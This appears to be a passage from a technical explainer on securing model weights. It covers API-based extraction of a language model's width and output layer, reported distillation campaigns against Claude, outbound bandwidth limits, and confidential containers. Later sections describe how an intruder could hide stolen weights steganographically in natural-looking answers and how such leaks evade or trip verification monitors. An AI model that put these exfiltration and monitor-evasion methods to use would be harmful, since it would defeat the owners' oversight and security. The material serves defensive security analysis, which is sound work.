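Suppose that Ash's file contains malicious code, perhaps because Ash's developers built on a model they had downloaded from a stranger. The code runs as root in Ash's virtual machine and can read Ash's prompts and weights. The only credential it finds gives access to those same weights. The host drops its requests to the metadata service, the log server and Birch's machine.

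Most of the paths that Wiz reported would have ended at one of the cheaper layers:

| Reported path | What closes it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face: metadata service, then the cluster's secrets | default-deny network; a separate identity with few rights would also limit the loss |
| Hugging Face: overwriting images in a shared registry | separate identities, if the registry checks them |
| Replicate: a trusted neighbour's connection to the queue | a virtual machine per tenant, with the trusted program outside it |
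| SAP: the log server and its Amazon credentials | default-deny network |
| SAP: other customers' file shares | default-deny network; access to one model each, if it also covers training data |
| SAP: the deployment service | default-deny network; separate identities, if the service checks them |
| Replicate in 2025: escape through GPU tooling | a virtual machine per tenant, since the tooling runs inside it |

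A virtual machine would not have blocked either of the Hugging Face attack paths or any of the SAP ones, because a tenant who can reach an open deployment service can take over the cluster as easily from a virtual machine as from a container. Separate identities and network rules would not have stopped the attack on Replicate's queue, because the researchers used a connection that the rules allowed and another program's login.

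If the company later builds applications for Ash and Birch, as Hugging Face does in Spaces, it needs to separate the build stage in the same way. Ash's build identity should be able to write its finished image to Ash's part of the registry and nowhere else. Each insurer should also have its own request queue, so that an intruder who stole the login to Ash's queue could not read Birch's claims.

The design separates Ash from Birch, but Ash's model server must still separate its own users from each other. Both insurers also still depend on the company that owns the host.

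The two virtual machines would together use half a processor core and 260 MiB of memory, based on Google's figures for Kata Containers. The bigger drawback is that Birch's GPU sits idle whenever Birch has no claims to process. That may be acceptable for two paying insurers, but not for a site that lets visitors try thousands of rarely used models. Such a site could run models under gVisor, with one tenant at a time on each GPU, and accept the remaining risk from NVIDIA's driver. It could keep the other three layers unchanged, since none of them requires a separate GPU for each customer.

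## Copying a model through its own API: OpenAI and Anthropic

A separate virtual machine for each customer stops Ash from reaching Birch's weight files, but it doesn't prevent a caller with a valid key from sending ordinary questions and keeping the answers. Every answer depends on the weights and so carries some information about them. In 2024, researchers used that information to recover a small part of two OpenAI models. In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using millions of answers from its Claude models to train their own.

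### Solving for a small model

Suppose the insurance company scores claims for fraud using two numbers, the amount claimed and the age of the policy. Its model, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1 with a standard formula. A caller can reverse the formula, so each answer gives him one equation with three unknowns, the two weights and the constant. Three answers are normally enough to find them. A model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 answers.

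Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one on Amazon's service in 70 seconds with 650 queries, which would have cost 33 cents at Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries. When a service returned only its prediction, without a confidence score, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

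### Why a language model's scores reveal its width

A large language model has billions of weights and too many non-linear steps for anyone to solve it like this. Its last step is much simpler. By then the model has reduced the prompt to an internal vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden width. A matrix called W holds one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the numbers in its row by the matching numbers in the vector and adds up the results:

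scores = W × internal vector

The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) relies on W having far more rows than columns. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4, and its number of columns is the model's hidden width, typically a few thousand in a large model. A list of 100,000 scores therefore contains only a few thousand independent numbers.

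A caller can put the lists of scores for many prompts side by side as the columns of a table. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be built by scaling and adding the others. It can't exceed *d*, because every column is W multiplied by a list of only *d* numbers. As the caller adds prompts, the rank grows until it reaches *d* and then stops.

For example, a toy model might have five tokens and *d* = 2. The caller sees the scores in the last three columns, but not W or the internal vectors:

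| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, vector (3, 1) | Prompt 2, vector (1, 2) | Prompt 3, vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| reject | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| refer | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| pay | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| wait | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In every row, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 1 plus twice the score for prompt 2. For "pay", for example, 7 + 2 × 4 = 15. The caller can build the column for any further prompt from the first two, so the rank is 2 and the caller has found *d*.

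He can also learn a good deal about W from the scores for prompts 1 and 2. In W, the row for "refer" is the sum of the rows for "approve" and "reject", and the scores he sees add up the same way: (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3). He has recovered how the tokens relate to each other, but not the model's own numbers. More answers won't help, because a different W with correspondingly different internal vectors would produce the same scores.

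Computers round real scores, so the columns never match perfectly. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The contributions fall sharply after the last genuine direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave a width of 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, which they traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

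### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every score. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also let callers add a bias to chosen tokens, which developers use to encourage or forbid particular words. A caller could use this bias to bring different tokens into the top five in turn, read their values and then subtract the bias.

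OpenAI permitted tests on five models and confirmed that the researchers had found the correct width of each. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
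| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted W from ada and babbage, then deleted what they had taken. To protect the weights, they did not extract W from the other three models, according to the notes to their results, although one sentence in the paper implies that they did.

W is only a small part of a model. LLaMA 7B, an open model on which the researchers also tested the method, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its W holds 131 million numbers, about 2 per cent of the model's 7 billion parameters. In the 65-billion-parameter version the share is 0.4 per cent. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for recovering this layer and no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the steps in between are non-linear. However, the width gives competitors a clue to the size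 of a model whose developer keeps that secret.

### Restricting the scores

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. The options that the researchers had proposed all have a cost:

- A provider can refuse requests that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities. The attack then costs about ten times as much but still works.
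- Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens blocks the attack. Developers lose a tool for steering a model towards certain words, which some researchers also use to imitate the effects of further training.
- Random noise in the scores hides the pattern, but it may make them less useful to everyone.
- A provider can limit biased requests for any one prompt. It then has to count requests from all accounts together, since a caller could divide them among several, and a common record of everybody's prompts is a privacy risk.
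- After training, a developer can add false dimensions to W so that the model appears wider than it is. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide.

A provider can remove most of the risk of this kind of extraction by returning less numerical detail, and many customers won't notice. This doesn't stop a company from distilling the model, because distillation needs only the text that customers pay for.

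### Anthropic's account of February 2026

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training a cheaper "student" model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Reported grounds for naming the company |
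|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, computer vision | metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also relied on matching internet addresses and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

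Links to named employees are stronger evidence than large volumes of traffic, because many unrelated people can use the same proxy service, which hides where requests come from. Anthropic described its evidence without releasing the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, and used it in the same post to argue for US export controls on advanced chips.

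TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly, and they had not answered a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the companies' gains were "substantial" but that Anthropic could not measure them precisely. The number of exchanges is not a reliable measure of those gains, since a developer might discard most of the answers or learn a great deal from a few good ones.

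### Later accusations from companies and governments

In a letter to Congress of 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and said that Chinese companies used third-party routing services to get around its restrictions (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google made similar accusations that month.

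Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic sent two senators a letter accusing Alibaba of using fake accounts. Uren reports 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported still larger numbers, from campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Alibaba's total covers part of the same period as the June letter, so the two can't be added. DeepSeek's traffic was 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February,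 but some of that rise may come from better detection.

On 8 September three US agencies backed the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models.

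Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates and Anthropic's own report. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. Moonshot may have obtained the data indirectly, or the agencies may have had other evidence.

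### Why a limit on each account fails

The published figures show how ordinary a distiller's individual accounts can look. The last column is an average, so some accounts must have been busier:

| Campaign reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 |
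| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

A clerk at the insurance company could easily ask an assistant 26 questions in a day. A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would have had no effect on three of these campaigns if they had spread their requests evenly. It would have cut Alibaba's busiest day from 3 million exchanges to 350,000, unless Alibaba had used 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Anthropic had already counted over 25,000 accounts in the spring.

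To halve the volume of the spring campaign, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to 13 exchanges a day, which many paying customers would use up by midday. The distiller could then restore the original volume by doubling the number of accounts. A gateway's budget for each key has the same weakness.

Limits still make distillation harder. Every extra account needs an email address, a payment method and perhaps a phone number, and gives the provider another chance to notice something odd.

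### Identity checks and linked accounts

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it suspects they are reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve. It has also tightened checks on student, security researcher and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had often exploited.

Uren describes a grey market in China that exists largely to defeat such checks. Its suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and false documents, and some recruit people in poorer countries to complete checks in person. These recruits can pass an identity check under their real names and then hand the account to somebody else, so the check, like an API key, does not show who later sends the requests.

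Most of the market's customers, including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, are not distillers. They pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than official prices. Resellers can charge so little because they collect free trial credits, share one subscription among several people, and sometimes secretly substitute a cheaper model. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Uren doubts that the US government can close such a profitable market. He notes that the temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026 would probably have prevented distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

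Linking accounts works better than examining them separately. If five of the insurer's brokers paid with the same card, signed up within the same minute and sent variations on the same prompt, the insurer could treat them as one customer with one limit. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared network does not show which company is responsible.

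The distillers also spread their work across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, each of which sees only part of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that these companies compare what they see. This would expose more campaigns, but it would also give more companies information about how ordinary customers use AI.

### Recognising distillation from its behaviour

A single distillation prompt may be harmless, such as Anthropic's example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning fully. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all targeting one ability. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to recognise such patterns. The US agencies suggest also watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy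 use.

Distillers can avoid repetitive prompts by using other people's questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The requests were as varied as normal traffic because they came from real people with different problems. Some contained working passwords and police or company data, whose owners probably didn't know that Anthropic would receive them.

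Other companies buy conversations that have already taken place. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service, apparently to collect its users' exchanges with American models. The person asking the questions may be a student, and the company that trains on the exchange need not send any requests itself. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that purchased logs make the practice hard to stop entirely. Limits and classifiers at the API can affect this trade only by detecting the resellers.

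Even a good classifier will flag some innocent customers. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a provider has a million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that flags 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and 1 per cent of the others will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 9,750 innocent ones. If the provider bans them all, about three in ten of the banned customers will have done nothing wrong. Asking flagged customers to verify their identity is less harsh than banning them, though some may be unable or unwilling.

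Outsiders know little about how well these systems work in practice. Zhou and colleagues reviewed research on hosted models and found that researchers test defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

### Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which is valuable to a distiller because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. It has also stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation before the reasoning, since attackers did this to make Claude reveal it. Several companies had already found ways to recover reasoning that Anthropic meant to hide, and Anthropic is still strengthening these defences.

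A student model can still learn from the final answers and the code, which remain available. Legitimate users lose some information. If Claude leaves the date of an accident out of a claim summary, the insurer's developer has less to examine when trying to find out why. Researchers who study whether a model's stated reasoning matches its answer have the same problem.

The US agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. This could do more harm than a ban when the suspicion is wrong. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but an insurer that received slightly worse answers might use them to settle claims without noticing. The method may also fail against actual distillers, who, according to the agencies, already test answers for signs of such countermeasures.

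Refusing requests on certain subjects has reportedly stopped at least one attempt to copy a model's skills. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model, which its staff considered less well protected. However, people who defend computer systems also ask about software flaws, and strict refusals can hinder their work.

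### Whether distillation is theft

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation. It argues that the copier saves much of the cost of developing those abilities and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

China's government rejects the accusation. According to a translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies that learn from Chinese models. The ministry also objects to user agreements that exclude whole regions, and threatens countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and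 smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Tian accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months after the report. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

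Western critics point out that American developers trained their models on other people's work. Computer Weekly mentions widespread accusations that they used data without permission, and Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books and articles copied from the web. This makes it awkward for those developers to argue that learning from someone else's output is always theft. It does not excuse the use of stolen payment cards and API keys, which Anthropic says was common to many of the account networks.

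How a company gained access to a model is a separate question from what it did with the answers. Using a stolen card or key harms its owner even if nobody trains a model. A customer who pays in full and then trains a competing model against the provider's terms has broken a contract. Calling this theft is more contentious, because the customer received the answers they paid for and has only an imitation of the model, unlike someone who copies the weight files. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of "corporate law", but in its February post Anthropic cited only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

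Permission also matters to the charge of double standards. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5 for others to use, so this differs from using false accounts to reach a model that its owner keeps private. The US agencies' case is weaker on one item for the same reason, because their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had also published.

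## Protecting weights after a break-in: outbound limits and confidential containers

Once an intruder controls a model server or its host, login checks and container isolation no longer protect the weights. The owner can still slow the theft by limiting how much data can leave the network, or keep the decrypted weights in memory that the host cannot read. Anthropic announced outbound limits in 2025. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs programs such as model servers in protected memory on Kubernetes.

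### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who wants them. The 2024 RAND report that counted 38 ways to attack model weights also defines five security levels, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them:

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop |
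|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading institutions, such as the intelligence services of large states |
| SL5 | most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

### What Anthropic introduced in May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls that aim to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

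Anthropic's standard excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. The standard therefore covers most SL3 attackers but not all insiders, and it does not aim for SL4. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion that same month because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relatively few employees could steal a model, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

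Anthropic nevertheless restricts these employees through two-party control. Anyone who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account less likely to expose the weights, but the second approval doesn't help if the thief can supply it himself, as LiteLLM's attacker did with two stolen tokens. A physical key makes this harder because it can't be copied out of a log.

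Two-party control applies to people, so an intruder who takes over a model server can use the server's own access to the weights without anyone's approval. Anthropic's outbound limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, address this by restricting the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights. Security systems can block a transfer if the traffic is unusual. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing a model unnoticed would be very difficult. It gave no figures for the limits.

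### How long a model takes to leave

Outbound limits exploit the size of the weights. A password fits into one message, but the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte. An intruder can shrink them first by quantising them, for example from 16 bits per weight to four, which leaves a slightly worse model a quarter of the size:

| Limit on outbound data | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes, after quantising |
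|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 3 days |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 289 days |

A thief who started copying a terabyte of weights on Friday evening at 10 megabytes a second could finish before anyone returned on Monday. An outbound limit of 100 kilobytes a second would give the owner nearly four months to notice, or about one month if the thief quantises the model first.

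The outbound limit has to cover all the servers together. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 100 kilobytes a second, together they would send out a terabyte of weights in under 17 minutes.

Owners also have legitimate reasons to send weights out, such as to supply a new data centre. Each transfer needs an exception to the outbound limit, which an intruder may also be able to use. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work it still had to do.

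### Why a busy service cannot set a very low limit

Suppose the insurance company's claims model produces 20,000 answers a day, each about 2 kilobytes. That is 40 megabytes a day, or less than half a kilobyte a second on average. The company could set a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, which would leave plenty of room for busy periods. If the model is 140 gigabytes, copying it out at that rate would take 162 days.

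A large provider can't limit outbound traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a service that sends a terabyte a day, or nearly 12 megabytes a second on average. The limit would block more than 99 per cent of its answers. But if the provider allows the full terabyte, an intruder who replaced all the answers with pieces of a one-terabyte model could copy the whole model out in a day.

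Customers would notice raw numbers in their answers, and a simple filter could catch them, so a careful intruder would hide the weights in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography.

### Hiding weights in plausible answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to pick one. An intruder can instead choose tokens to encode data. If "the claimant said" and "the claimant stated" are about equally likely, he can use "said" for a 0 and "stated" for a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account asks for summaries and reads the hidden bits from the wording. A filter for strange language will not detect the data, because the wording is still natural.

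The server calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, it should pick the same tokens again. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the API server record all three with each answer, and that a trusted machine recalculate a random sample of the answers. This takes less computation than producing the answers, because the machine can check every token of a finished answer in one pass.

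The check can't demand an exact match. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on what else is in the batch, and in the researchers' experiments this left the choice open for about 2 per cent of tokens. An intruder can still hide data in these. The checker therefore estimates how likely each token was, given the seed, and puts it in one of three classes:

- A safe token is likely enough for rounding to explain it.
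- A suspicious token is unlikely, but it is among the tokens that the model itself ranked highest. If the checker accepts the top eight, each suspicious token can carry at most three bits.
- A dangerous token is unlikely and also outside that group. It could carry many more bits, because the intruder could have chosen it from the whole vocabulary.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers calculate that an intruder could smuggle out data using less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity. A theft that would otherwise take a day would then take more than 200 days. They expect real attackers to smuggle out less than this limit allows.

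The paper gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² per cent in another, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to tokens, the higher figure means up to five false flags in every 500-token answer, and the lower one means a false flag in about one answer in 20. A security team at a service with millions of users could not investigate all the flags by hand at either rate, so the alarm has to combine evidence from many tokens.

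The provider needs to check only a small part of its traffic. A terabyte a day is about 500 million answers of 2 kilobytes each. If an intruder altered 1 per cent of them, checking one answer in 5,000 would find about 1,000 altered ones a day.

The calculation assumes that an intruder can get the weights out only through the model's answers. Limiting all other outbound traffic helps make this true, but the calculation does not cover an intruder who carries off a disk or encodes data in the timing of replies. It also assumes that the intruder cannot reach the logs or the checking machine, or predict which answers the machine will check. Rinberg and colleagues intend their method mainly for the step from SL3 to SL4.

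### False alarms and leaks too slow to detect

Rinberg and colleagues left each provider to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised a false alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest traffic streams within 250 answers. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because he chose only among the model's most likely tokens, which are classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

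Their own method tests whole answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes, then keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer has a larger mismatch than rounding usually causes, and falls otherwise. A single odd answer changes the score little, but a steady excess raises it until it reaches 200 and triggers the alarm.

The limit on false alarms comes from the mathematics of fair bets. A gambler who starts with one pound, plays a fair game and never borrows has at most a one-in-200 chance of reaching 200 pounds, however long he plays. With honest traffic, the score is no more likely to grow 200-fold. Allowing for an unlucky calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee applies only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration.

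An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch. He can work out which token an honest server would have chosen and depart from it only where two tokens were nearly tied, so that his choices look like rounding errors. The last two columns of the table show the fastest such leak that the researchers tested:

| Model | Seed unknown: median answers before the alarm | Seed known: hidden bits per 1,000 tokens | Seed known: streams caught within 250 answers |
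|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 36 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 47 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 46 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 30 | 0% |

The last two models activate only some of their parts for each token. Their honest answers contained more large mismatches, which made the intruder harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design causes the extra mismatches.

If a server running Qwen3-30B-A3B produced a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens at four bytes each, an intruder who altered every answer could remove only about 950 megabytes a day undetected. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit into 17 answers of 500 tokens. Checking answers can therefore protect a large model, but it gives almost no protection to passwords on the same server.

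Keeping the seed from the intruder would help, but the server normally needs it to choose tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest supplying the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. They acknowledge that this may be too slow, since a model server has to produce tokens quickly.

### What Anthropic still promises after its 2026 rewrite

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model passed a certain level of capability. In version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

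This promise covers the overall strength of the protections. It refers to "noteworthy security controls" without listing outbound limits or two-party control, and it allows specifics to change. Anthropic could therefore replace either control with something equally strong. The company has committed to tracking noteworthy changes and reporting them, generally in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

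The policy mentions RAND's SL4 only in its industry-wide recommendations, which call for roughly that level of security around models that could replace scarce weapons experts or largely automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

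Anthropic has also become less confident about isolated networks, which have no outside connection. In 2025 it described outbound limits as a step towards keeping weights on such networks. By May 2026, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It had also postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects, which include "provable inference", from May to September so that staff could work on a long list of smaller improvements. Warr, who worked on both papers about hidden weights, is at Anthropic.

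Anthropic's incidents so far are weak evidence of how well its weight controls work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors had not broken into a model server. They were sending queries, and an outbound limit doesn't stop that kind of unauthorised use.

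### Keeping weights secret from the host

Outbound limits leave the weights readable on the server. They also depend on whoever runs the network, which is a problem for Ash, the smaller insurer that keeps its model on the insurance company's machine. Ash's virtual machine separates it from the other customer, Birch, but the insurance company owns the host and can look inside the virtual machine.

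Deshmukh and Banerjee's *Memory Protection for AI ML Model Inferencing* demonstrates that someone with control of the host could read the memory of a program in an ordinary container or in one of the small virtual machines that Kata Containers creates. With Kata's support for confidential computing turned on, they could no longer read it.

Deshmukh and Banerjee propose using Confidential Containers with KServe, a platform for running model servers on Kubernetes. With a GPU that supports confidential computing, Ash could protect its model as follows:

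1. Ash encrypts its weight files and uploads them. It keeps the decryption key in a key broker, a program on its own premises that releases keys under set conditions.
2. KServe starts Ash's model server in a pod. Confidential Containers puts the pod in a small virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key the host's software can't read.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that started the virtual machine and signs it. The GPU signs a similar statement about itself. These signed statements are the attestation.
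4. Ash's broker checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the fingerprints against a list that Ash has approved. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
5. The model server decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU through an encrypted channel. The GPU blocks the host from reading its memory while it runs the model.

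If the hosting company added a program to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the broker would withhold the key. The approved fingerprint and rules have to cover the model server as well as the operating system beneath it. Otherwise the company could start an approved virtual machine, run its own program inside it and receive Ash's key.

The table compares this with an ordinary virtual machine that loads the same encrypted files:

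| What the intruder controls | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential container |
|---|---|---|
| The storage system | encrypted files | encrypted files |
| The host, as root | weights, read from memory | encrypted memory |
| The image that the model server starts from | weights, once decrypted | no key, if the approved fingerprint covers the image |
| The running model server | weights | weights |

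Confidential Containers therefore protects Ash mainly against staff at the hosting company and criminals who gain root on its machines, who are SL3 attackers. Deshmukh and Banerjee advise using it only where models and data are most exposed, since not every component needs protected memory.

### The cost in speed, and physical attacks

In tests, the confidential version of GIFT lost at most 10.7 per cent of its throughput, which gives a rough idea of the slowdown to expect. The hardware caused most of that loss, which Shi and colleagues attribute largely to the extra work of moving data between the processor and the GPU. They used a single GPU, so the slowdown may differ for a model spread over several.

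Someone who can open the machine may be able to defeat its hardware protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

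Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable limit for a chip maker to set, but it matters to Ash because the hosting company's technicians can open the machine whenever they like. Ash could have its broker release keys only to particular machines in a data centre with guards and inspections. It would then depend on the data centre's security as well as the chip's, and a state agency that could send someone inside might still get the weights.

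### What attestation cannot fix

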